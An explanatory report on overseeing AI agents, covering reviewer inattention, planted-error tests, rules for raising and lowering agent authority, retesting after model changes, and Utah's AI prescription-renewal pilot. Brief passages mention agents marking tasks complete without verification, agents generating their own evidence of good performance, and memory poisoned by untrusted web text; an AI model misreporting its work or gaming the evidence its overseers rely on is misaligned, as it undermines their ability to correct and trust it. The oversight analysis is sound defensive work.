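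*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, their approval rate for this code rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The study had no measure of code quality, so the agents may simply have improved. However, the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits declining attention better than justified trust.

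### Measuring the reviewers

An organization can look for signs of inattention in its approval logs, though each sign can mislead.

| Measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening a request to approving it | Many approvals faster than anyone could read the case | A request may sit open while the reviewer does something else |
| Edit rate | Almost no changes, or only changes of wording | A good agent needs few edits |
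| Rejection rate | Close to zero, and falling with each reviewer's experience | A good agent deserves few rejections |
| Evidence opened | Approvals without a look at the order record | Opening a record is not the same as reading it |

Review time has to be measured from when the reviewer opens the request. Among the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. A manager who saw only that figure might conclude that reviewers were reading more carefully.

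Planted errors measure attention more directly. The shop puts a wrong proposal in the employees' queue, such as a refund to a card that doesn't match the order, and records whether they stop it. Software must block the payment even if an employee approves it, and the shop should test that block before planting any errors, so that it doesn't pay out real money. Airport security does something similar, using software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

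If employees catch all 29 planted errors, the shop can be 95% confident that their catch rate is above 90%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three (0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%). If they miss one, the shop needs 46 planted errors to support the same claim. At one planted error per hundred requests, planting 29 would take between seven and eight weeks. The catch rate is for the team as a whole, so it could be high even if one employee is careless.

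The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, including hard-to-spot ones. They should also be rare. If one request in ten contained a planted error, employees would look harder than usual and the test would overstate their normal catch rate. Bainbridge also thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The shop can reduce the risk of this loss of trust by telling employees about the test in advance, revealing each planted error as soon as they have decided on it, and leaving planted errors out of the agent's record.

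How high the catch rate must be depends on the agent. If the shop can tolerate wrong payments on a share *L* of requests, employees have to catch at least

*c* = 1 − *L*/*e*

of the errors. With a limit of 0.5% and an agent that errs in 2% of cases, that is 75%, which 11 planted errors without a miss would support. With an agent that errs in 0.4% of cases, the shop would meet its limit without any review.

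### When approval is only a click

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* requires evidence of real review before an agent can count as T2, the tier at which a person approves every material action. The logs should show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject the agent's proposals. If the logs consistently show reflexive approval, the deployment counts as T3, where the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it needs it, even though the software still has an approval button.

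This matters because agents with more authority should have to pass stricter tests. If nobody is really checking the agent's decisions, it is already acting alone on the basis of tests designed for a supervised agent. Reclassifying the bank's alert agent as T3 would require the bank to show that the agent recognizes cases it should hand over and that someone competent is ready to take them. Until the bank can show this, it should restore real review or remove the agent's authority to act.

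A bank may object that its staff approve quickly because the agent is nearly always right. If so, that could be a good reason to let the agent act alone, but the bank should make that case openly, with evidence of the agent's unaided error rate, and stop listing human approval as a safeguard.

Weak review also makes the evidence for promoting an agent unreliable. Organizations often plan to give an agent more authority once people rarely correct it, but the correction rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate. If the early refund agent errs in 2% of cases and employees catch 10% of the errors, they correct only 0.2% of its proposals. The manager, whose limit is a 0.5% error rate, might conclude that the agent is ready to pay customers alone. It would then make about 400 wrong payments a year, costing up to $20,000, four times what she is willing to lose.

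She can estimate the true error rate by dividing the correction rate by the catch rate on planted errors, which here gives 0.2% ÷ 10%, or 2%. This estimate is accurate only if reviewers catch planted errors about as often as real ones. A safer method is to have a senior employee decide a random sample of requests without seeing the agent's proposals. Those decisions can also replace the old approvals in future tests, since the old records mark every wrong payment that an employee approved as correct.

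### Fewer reviews, chosen better

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second is not necessarily safer, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's limited attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them the user had avoided requests altogether by switching on automatic approval. Others kept the requests but could not have judged them, because the screen showed a command without its effect on their files.

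*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several AI companies therefore favor asking people only about important or uncertain actions. Suppose software at the shop picks out 10% of requests that contain 60% of the better agent's errors. Employees would read 2,000 requests a year, and 3% of those would contain an error, up from 0.5%. If this brought their catch rate back to 80%, wrong payments would fall from 0.45% to 0.26% of requests, with a tenth of the work.

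That calculation holds only if the software chooses well and people's attention recovers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* supports the general approach with modeling but not with an experiment on reviewers. It also found only moderate agreement among people who labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, so the software will sometimes choose wrongly. The shop should add a random sample of the remaining requests to the queue to reveal errors the software keeps overlooking. It should also limit how many requests one customer can send to the queue, because an attacker could flood the reviewers.

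A clearer display can help reviewers but also reassure them too much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of a web-browsing agent's actions with 12 people. They found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. In earlier tests, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

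### Rotation and second checks

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck the cases when one reviewer has approved many in a row. They did not test either idea, but both would cost little, and short shifts would keep reviewers within the half-hour limit on watching. Rotation works best if employees spend the rest of their time deciding refunds themselves, because this maintains the skill they need when the agent hands them a case. Bainbridge similarly proposed that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

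Feedback may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the experiment, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice.

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect if they can outvote or rely on each other. Suppose three employees each catch 40% of errors, independently. If a majority must object before the shop stops a payment, together they catch only 35%, fewer than one person would catch alone. If any one of them can stop it, they catch 78%, though they also stop more correct payments. In practice they would catch less than 78%, because people tend to miss the same difficult cases and may relax when they know a colleague is also checking.

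An automatic checker doesn't get tired. In the tests that Hyrax describes, Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during a session. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models checking clinical notes were poor at noticing missing information, and none of five kinds of remedy made them good enough for this task. At the bank, such a checker might confirm every transaction in a report and overlook the one that the agent left out. The bank therefore needs to test the checker with planted errors too, including omissions.

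### Going straight to a safe state

The shop could also stop relying on a person's attention, as Waymo did. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. She added that nobody should build a process if it can fail within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By the same reasoning, an agent that holds a doubtful refund in a queue is better than one that relies on an employee to intervene within a minute.

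A safe state helps only when the agent or its software detects that something is wrong. It does not stop an incorrect payment that looks correct, which is the kind of error reviewers were there to catch. The agent's own error rate must therefore be low enough without reviewers.

Once a parallel run has shown that the agent meets the limit unaided, refunds of up to $50 are a good candidate for skipping the routine approval stage, because the losses are capped and employees can recheck a sample. The bank's alerts are a worse candidate, because wrongly closing one may go unnoticed for years. The bank should keep analysts in charge of closing alerts, give them fewer cases at a time, and plant enough errors to know whether they are still reading the cases.

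## Raising, lowering and renewing an agent's authority

Even with test results and working reviewers, someone must still decide when an agent should gain or lose authority. If the manager of the online shop decides by feel, she may promote the refund agent after a good month and demote it after an embarrassing mistake, when both could be luck. A sound rule written before the results come in protects her from this.

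### A promotion rule, step by step

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule for agents that learn a professional's way of working. The agent has a separate level of authority for each skill, so the shop's agent could act alone on lost parcels while still drafting replies to complaints. For each skill, the agent first observes, then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then prepares outputs that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

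Leaving the observation stage requires only a person's permission. Each later promotion works like this:

1. The system divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate *ρ* for each, meaning the share of outputs that a person had to correct.
2. The latest rate must be lower than the rate three windows earlier.
3. The latest rate must also be at or below a fixed ceiling.
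4. If the organization has a validated way to score quality, a set share of the outputs in the window must reach a minimum score.
5. A person authorizes the promotion, and the system records who did so.

The agent can never promote itself, and good results don't automatically lead to promotion. These principles are sensible, but Weber and Taneja's small pilot did not test the rule, since no agent moved up or down a level. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and another scored the answers. The scores rose when the agent had organized material about the professional's methods.

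### What the rule lets through

Suppose the shop uses windows of 50 refund requests and a ceiling of 4%, which allows up to two corrections per window. The agent's chance of passing a window then depends on its true correction rate, assuming that rate is steady.

| True correction rate | Meets the ceiling | Meets the ceiling and improves on three windows earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
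| 2% | 92% | 34% |
| 10% | 11% | 10% |

An agent with no corrections can never show improvement, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. The improvement condition also holds back a steady, good agent, which can meet it only through random variation, while it hardly affects the bad agent. The shop would do better to drop the condition, or to require only that the rate has not clearly risen.

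Repeated windows make the ceiling easier to meet by chance. An agent with a 10% correction rate has about an 11% chance of meeting it in any one window, but a new window starts every 50 requests. Over ten windows, the agent has about a 69% chance (1 − 0.888¹⁰) of meeting the ceiling at least once. At 20,000 requests a year, ten windows take about nine days.

The person who authorizes promotions could prevent this only if she sees more than the successful window. Across all ten windows, she would see about 50 corrections in 500 requests, which is clearly too many. She also needs evidence that reviewers are still reading the proposals, and Weber and Taneja, too, recommend checking this by planting errors.

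### Correcting for repeated attempts

A sequential test lets testers look at the results as often as they like without increasing the risk of passing a bad agent. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, use one to check updates to language models, and the same mathematics works for error rates. After *t* cases with *S* errors, testers calculate a ratio for every possible error rate *p*:

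*M*(*p*) = B(1 + *S*, 1 + *t* − *S*) / (*pˢ*(1 − *p*)*ᵗ⁻ˢ*)

The numerator, a standard function called the beta function, is the probability of the observed sequence of results averaged over all possible error rates. The denominator is the probability of that same sequence if the error rate is exactly *p*. A high ratio means that *p* explains the results badly. If *p* is the true rate, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, no matter how long the test runs. Testers can therefore rule out every *p* whose ratio reaches 20. The highest remaining rate is a 95% upper bound on the true error rate, and it remains valid even if they check it every day.

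This freedom lets the manager check the bound every morning and promote the agent on the first day it falls below her limit, but it requires more cases. To show an error rate below 0.5%, the shop would need about 2,130 requests without an error, compared with 600 in a single test of fixed size.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses an older method that needs fewer cases, the sequential probability ratio test. Testers name a good rate and a bad rate in advance, update the evidence after every case, and stop when it clearly favors one of the two. If the shop wants to distinguish a 0.1% error rate from a 0.5% one, a good agent would pass after about 1,100 requests on average, compared with 1,551 in the fixed test with similar risks. The test needs fewer requests because it only has to decide between those two rates.

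Both methods assume that the agent stays the same during the test. A developer who submits a new version after every failure starts a new test each time, and a bad version may eventually pass by luck. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by dividing a total 5% risk of passing a bad version among all the candidates. In its worked example, the first candidate uses about three of the five percentage points. If later shares shrink with the square of the attempt number, the total never exceeds 5%. The shop's first candidate would then need about 700 requests without an error, the second about 970 and the tenth about 1,620. The longer tests give the developer a reason to submit only versions that are likely to pass.

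### Trust scores and separate gates

Many schemes combine several measurements into one trust score. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes one that scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy has 25% of the weight, safety, consistency and compliance have 20% each, and efficiency has 15%. An agent with zero for safety and perfect marks elsewhere would score 80, which would put it in the "trusted" tier and let it change things without approval. AWS prevents this by setting a separate minimum for safety that applies whatever the overall score. AWS reports no results from using the scheme.

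*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, deliberately lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another. Its score gives equal weight to accuracy in simulations and the rate of bad cases found by inspection. A new version that is four points more accurate but has a bad-case rate three points higher would pass this step, though it would still need an online comparison with the current version and a person's approval before taking over. This kind of trade-off is reasonable between speed and politeness, but the shop would not want it if the extra bad cases were missed injury complaints.

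The alternative is a set of gates that must all be passed. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) compared gates with a weighted score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to change a file. Half contained a fault, such as a hidden password or a path leading outside the permitted folder. With weights and a threshold from a software vendor's published example, the score allowed 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked, while the gates allowed none.

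But when Zabolotnii lowered the score's threshold, the score made exactly the same decisions as the gates. He proved that, for yes-or-no warning signals, the two agree when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any single warning is then enough to refuse. The important question is therefore whether good results elsewhere can cancel a serious warning. The answer is obvious with gates, but with a score it has to be worked out from the weights and threshold.

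Gates also block only the faults their detectors can find. A different company's model then wrote 79 new faulty changes without seeing the gates, and both the gates and the adjusted score let 35 of them through. Some of those faults were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, but others exposed weaknesses that nobody had noticed. A team that replaces its trust score with gates still has to look for faults that no gate covers.

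### Separating assurance from authority

A certificate does not by itself grant authority. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) builds this separation between certification and authority into software. In this system, evidence supports claims about the agent, a policy determines how much authority those claims justify, and the person responsible sets a limit on that authority.

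Shajari also distinguishes valid evidence from applicable evidence. A trading agent may have passed a sound test in calm markets. During a crash, the agent and the test are the same, but the result no longer applies because the market has changed. The system should then cut the agent's trading limits or require approval, and it can restore the agent's authority when the evidence applies again. Similarly, the shop's March test is still valid in January, but it does not apply to gift returns, which it left out.

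The ceiling protects against evidence that looks better than it is. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that authority may depend on performance only if there is also "a bound that no performance can move". Their reason is that an agent often produces much of its own evidence, such as test results and records of completed tasks. If the manager sets the ceiling at $50, a perfect record can raise the agent's authority to $50 at most, unless she makes a new decision to raise the ceiling.

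Shajari's prototype handled such changes correctly in a simulated trading system. That shows the design can work as software, but not that it would prevent losses in a real market.

### Evidence gates in three fields

Researchers have recently proposed gates for particular kinds of work, and one company has used some.

| Field | Example of a gate | Tried in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Before the agent hands back work without step-by-step approval, every claim that a task is finished must be verified or flagged | No, but researchers measured how far current work is from the standard |
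| Crisis mapping | Before live trials, the agent must reproduce maps from past emergencies within the mapping service's tolerance | No |
| Cloud networks | Before a repair routine gets fixed steps, it needs ten successful runs without a safety violation | Yes, for eight months |

In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) propose five levels of authority for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. They examined 45 real sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit. Of the tasks that the agent marked complete after editing, 42% had been checked between the edit and being marked complete. The proposed target for a team of agents working with little supervision is 95%. All the sessions came from one developer using one product, so other teams' figures may differ. Failed checks also counted, so the share of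 working code may be lower still.

In *Trust Before Autonomy*, Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026) propose five gates for agents that map floods and fires from satellite images. An agent would first repeat benchmark tasks, including some that cannot be answered, such as measuring a flood hidden by cloud. It would then redo past emergencies, work silently alongside analysts during live ones, submit maps to the normal quality checks, and finally handle low-risk subtasks alone. No agent has formally passed even the first gate, partly because none of the 12 benchmark studies they reviewed measures everything that gate requires. They conclude that current evidence supports only assistive roles.

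*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes gates in actual use at Microsoft's Azure cloud business, in a system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. When a new kind of incident appears, an agent investigates freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. After at least ten successful runs with no safety violations and nearly always the same actions, the system turns the solution into a routine with fixed steps, in which a language model only interprets information. Ordinary software replaces the model completely once the routine has run successfully at least 50 times, the model's interpretations have been consistent, and a person has completed a review.

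This kind of promotion removes human approval but also much of the agent's freedom, so it is safer than letting the original agent act alone. Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by ordinary software rose from zero to about 45%, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70%. Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and none visibly affected customers. Malik works for the company, and without a comparison group, it is unclear how much the gates contributed to these results. Ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the later checks and the possibility of demotion are important.

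### Demotion

Demotion should be faster and easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion usually wastes some staff time, while a late one can do much more harm. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, requires three to eight work cycles at a level before a promotion, depending on the level. It demotes an agent immediately after a critical error, after two cycles in a row above the error limit, or when there are too few people to check its work. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval.

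Human overrides are another useful trigger. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a companion paper to Malik's, a pattern of overrides leads to an automatic review and possibly a demotion. Overrides become a weaker signal once an agent acts alone, however, so the shop needs its random rechecks of refunds as evidence for a demotion.

There is less agreement about who may restore the agent's authority. Weber and Taneja require the agent to meet every promotion condition again and a person to reauthorize it. Microsoft's system can restore authority without a person. When a firmware update changed the format of some network data and a fixed routine failed, the system moved it back to the version that used a language model, then promoted it again after a series of clean runs. Automatic restoration is reasonable for a known technical fault that tests can reproduce. But if the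 refund agent paid strangers for reasons nobody understands, a week without errors would be poor evidence that the fault was gone, so a person should find the cause first.

#### Avoiding constant switching

An agent close to a threshold may keep moving between levels. Suppose the shop promotes the refund agent when a window of 50 has two or fewer corrections and demotes it when a window has three or more. An agent with a true correction rate of 4% would be demoted about one window in three, even though its performance hadn't changed.

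The shop can fix this by leaving a gap between the two thresholds. If it demotes only at six corrections, that agent reaches that number about once in 70 windows. Detection is slower, though, since an agent whose correction rate has risen to 10% would reach six in only about 38% of windows. The shop can accept this delay for small errors if a single grave one, such as a missed injury complaint, still causes immediate demotion. AWS uses a similar gap of five points on its trust score. A minimum waiting period before any new promotion would also help.

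#### Work in progress

A demotion may come too late for actions the agent has already started. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that the system approves and queues under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as approved would still send the order. The last piece of software before the market therefore has to compare the order's version number with the current one, reject the old order and require a new approval.

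The shop needs the same check in its payment system. If the shop demotes the agent at two o'clock, refunds waiting in the queue should go to employees. Zabolotnii applies this principle to human approval too, so an employee's approval lapses if the amount, the policy or the software version changes before payment, but remains valid after the employee leaves work.

Whatever caused the demotion may have started earlier and affected refunds the agent has already paid, so an employee should recheck a larger sample of decisions going back to the last good result.

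### Which changes void a certificate

Most agents soon change. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* attaches to each certificate a machine-readable list of the changes that void it, so the system can suspend the certificate the same day a vendor ships a new model version. For the refund agent, the list might look like this.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
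| New model | Any decision may change, including ones that seem unrelated | Everything, at least by comparing it with the old model |
| New tool, such as one for issuing vouchers | The agent can do things that nobody tested, or use the tool where it should use another | The new action, attempts to misuse it, and a sample of ordinary refunds |
| New data source, such as a courier's tracking feed | Wrong or hostile information may enter decisions | Cases with missing, false and malicious data |
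| New user group, such as business customers | The old sample says little about their requests | A full sample from the new group |
| Removal of a safeguard, such as the daily cap | Errors that used to be harmless now cost money | The agent's behavior without the safeguard, and the largest possible loss |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other physical systems, adds incidents and newly discovered hazards to such a list. Either can show that an old test was incomplete, even when nobody has changed the system.

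Authority can also become outdated when only the task changes. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it. The model and its tools stay the same, but the agent's next mistake could reach every user. They also treat stored memory as a possible source of change, since an agent may save text from an untrusted web page and later follow it as a rule.

A voided certificate doesn't have to stop the work. If the old model is still available, the shop can keep using it under the old certificate while the new model runs in parallel. If the vendor withdraws the old model, the agent should return to preparing refunds for approval until the new test is finished. The shop should therefore ask how much notice the vendor gives before withdrawing or changing a model.

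### Full or partial retesting

If the model changed every three months and each new model needed the shop's full four-week test, the agent would spend about a third of its time awaiting certification. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* does not specify which changes need a full test and which need only a limited one.

One shortcut is to test only what the update was meant to change. Regulators already allow something similar. Usama and Qadir note that the EU's AI Act exempts some changes from a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for future modifications. These arrangements depend on the update staying within its announced limits.

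Usama and Qadir found that updates to a model often change answers outside the area they were meant to affect. They trained language models of various sizes on narrow subjects or rules and compared the models' answers before and after, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Only about 7% to 36% of the answers that changed were within the intended area. After medical and legal updates to two models, accuracy outside the intended area moved by at most 1.3 points, but 7% to 13% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. An average score would have hidden nearly all of these switches. A different training method kept changes much narrower, but a shop that buys its model from a vendor usually can't choose how the vendor trains it.

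Their approach does suggest a cheaper way to retest. The shop can run both versions on the same requests and have employees judge only the ones where the decisions differ. Where the versions agree, the new one is wrong only if the old one was too, so

*e*(new) ≤ *e*(old) + *d*

where *e* is an error rate and *d* is the share of requests on which the versions differ and the new one is wrong. Suppose they differ on 40 of 2,000 requests and the new version is right every time. By the rule of three, *d* is below 0.15%. If the old version had made no errors in its 1,551 requests, its bound was about 0.19%, and the total of 0.34% is within the shop's limit of 0.5%. An employee has judged 40 requests instead of 2,000. If the old version had made three errors, its bound was already 0.5%, and the shop would need a new test.

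Because this shortcut adds two 95% bounds together, it guarantees only 90% confidence, and the error grows if the shop repeats it from version to version without a full test. The shortcut also works only for clear decisions such as paying or refusing. Usama and Qadir found that in open conversation, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies.

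Evidence on other forms of partial retesting is thin. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied stored routines that help a model find the right place to click on a screen. When a larger model replaced the old one, the researchers showed it the images the old model had selected, which took much less work than running each routine again. Adding some complete runs did not lead to better decisions. But no routine clearly changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse, so the experiment could not show whether the quicker method would have caught such a change, which is the kind that matters most.

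Isolated tests can also miss problems that appear in live conditions. In the *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) experiments, running updates silently alongside the live system revealed an average of 17 additional cases per round in which a component had drifted from its policy. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that reruns its whole evaluation before any change of model and then gives a new version 1% to 5% of the traffic.

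A sensible plan for the shop is to compare versions after every model update, and to run a full test once or twice a year and whenever the comparison leaves too little room below the limit. Floors, such as never missing an injury complaint, need a full retest after every update, because a single changed decision can violate them.

### Pressure to promote

An organization usually wants the agent to pass. Reading every refund proposal takes the shop's employees about 333 hours a year, and promotion would save most of that time. At Microsoft, lower cost was one of the main reasons for the system. This motive is legitimate, since savings are a large part of why anyone uses agents, but the person whose budget benefits should not be the only one to authorize the promotion.

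A manager under pressure may also change the details of the rule, such as by lengthening the window after a bad week, classifying an awkward error as the customer's fault or dropping a difficult group from the sample. Fixing these details in advance makes such changes visible. The record should also include failed attempts, because passing on the fifth try is weaker evidence than passing on the first.

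The same pressure makes demotion harder. Once the agent handles small refunds alone, the shop may give the employees who used to review them other work. If it later has to demote the agent, nobody will be free to take over about 400 requests a week, and the manager will be tempted to dismiss the warning. Before promoting the agent, she should decide who would do that work and test the arrangement for a day. She should go ahead only if the shop would be able to take the authority back.

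### Staying at a lower level

Many organizations choose not to give their agents the highest level of autonomy. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers limited autonomy to keep their systems stable. Models have improved since then, so some of those limits may now be unnecessary.

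Other requirements for human review would make sense with any model. At Microsoft, new kinds of incident always start at the supervised level, however well the agent has handled familiar ones. Review may also take little effort relative to the harm a mistake could cause, as when an analyst spends ten minutes on an alert that could involve a serious crime. And customers who appeal against a refusal may reasonably want a person to decide.

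Some decisions also come up too rarely for testing alone to justify promotion. The shop receives about 40 injury complaints a year. To let the agent settle them with a limit of 0.5% on wrong settlements, the shop would need 600 cases without an error. Collecting that many cases would take 15 years, and the model would change many times in that period.

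## A case in progress: prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and paid video visits with physicians. A patient who has run out of refills for a blood pressure drug can ask it for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. In the first phase, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later, if the state is satisfied, the AI will send renewals without waiting for a physician's check. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state promised to publish its findings.

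### The legal waiver

Software cannot hold a medical license, so letting an AI authorize renewals would normally break state law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) removes that obstacle for 12 months. The state and the company signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorize renewals, as long as the company follows the agreed procedures. The division also will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled.

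Other law still applies, so an injured patient can sue. Utah cannot waive federal law, which technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either. But the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Utah has approved the AI without certifying its performance. The state expressly declines to endorse the product, and most of the evidence is supposed to come from the pilot itself. Approving the AI before collecting most of the evidence is defensible while a physician checks every renewal, because the AI then has little authority. It will be harder to defend each time the AI is given more authority without enough new evidence to support the change.

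### What the AI may renew

The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including asthma inhalers, antidepressants, birth control and vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the exclusions also cover injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The AI may renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, without changing the dose.

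The AI first confirms the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of filled prescriptions. If everything matches, the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician.

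The AI must refer a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists know which renewals came from the AI and can send any of them back to a physician. Physicians are therefore the designated fallback in every phase of the pilot. Waiting for a physician is also fairly safe, provided the patient doesn't run out of pills first.

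The closed list of drugs is one of the best parts of the design because ordinary software can enforce it, but the list still needed correcting after launch. Several Utah-licensed clinicians had reviewed it before launch and had some drugs removed, but flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, remained. The state removed flecainide after members of its medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about such drugs. It also removed butalbital, a barbiturate found in some headache pills.

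The memorandum proposes separate conditions for other risky drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent surgery and painkillers that interact with them. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician's visit after about 90 days. The AI could never renew a short, tapering course of a steroid such as prednisone. These conditions match the domain to each drug's danger much better than one set of questions for the whole list would.

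### The three phases

| Phase | Cases, in the signed agreement | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The largest increase in authority comes between phases one and two, when the AI stops needing approval for each renewal. This moves it from T2 to T3 on the scale for financial agents and from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's clinical scale. Physicians still read every case in phase two, but a patient may take the first pill before anyone finds a mistake.

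Phase three saves most of the physicians' time but makes rare errors hard to find. If the AI made three serious errors in a month, a 5% sample would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time, and a 10% sample about 27% of the time. The agreement adds a quarterly analysis of referred cases, but that analysis will not include cases that the AI should have referred and didn't.

Published accounts disagree about how to count the first 250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* counts refills, while JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* counts renewals within each class of drug. The signed agreement counts 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group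 of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only if the office approves.

The new rule is better, because a good record with allergy tablets no longer helps to promote the AI for blood thinners. But it counts prescriptions, which is looser than counting patients. A patient with three prescriptions in one group now counts three times, and if the AI misunderstands the patient's history, all three renewals may be wrong.

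### A count without a pass mark

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one: how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It requires 250 cases to be completed but sets no required level for any of these measures.

The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the AI must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins. That leaves officials to decide what counts as consistent. Some flexibility is reasonable in a first experiment, since nobody knew beforehand how often physicians would disagree with such a system. But without a numerical threshold fixed in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether officials advanced the AI to the next phase because of the evidence or out of impatience.

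### The first results

Doctronic's application relied on a study, co-written by the company's two founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study is weak evidence about renewals because urgent-care patients usually have a new complaint, while a renewal often depends on whether a long-term drug still suits a patient whose kidney function, blood pressure or other medicines have changed.

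In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The table converts the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* into outcomes per 100 requests.

| What the AI did | What physicians decided | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 4 |
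| Recommended renewal | Neither found renewal appropriate on the information available | 2 |
| Referred the case | The referral was appropriate | 19 |
| Referred the case | The referral was too cautious | 9 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had not agreed, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also have a second physician review some of the renewals that the first had accepted.

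Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If physicians agreed with 91 of 100 recommendations, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 15%, compared with about 11% if they agreed with 910 of 1,000. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch, but we can't infer the number from that, because the state has changed how many cases the phase requires and must approve any move to the next phase.

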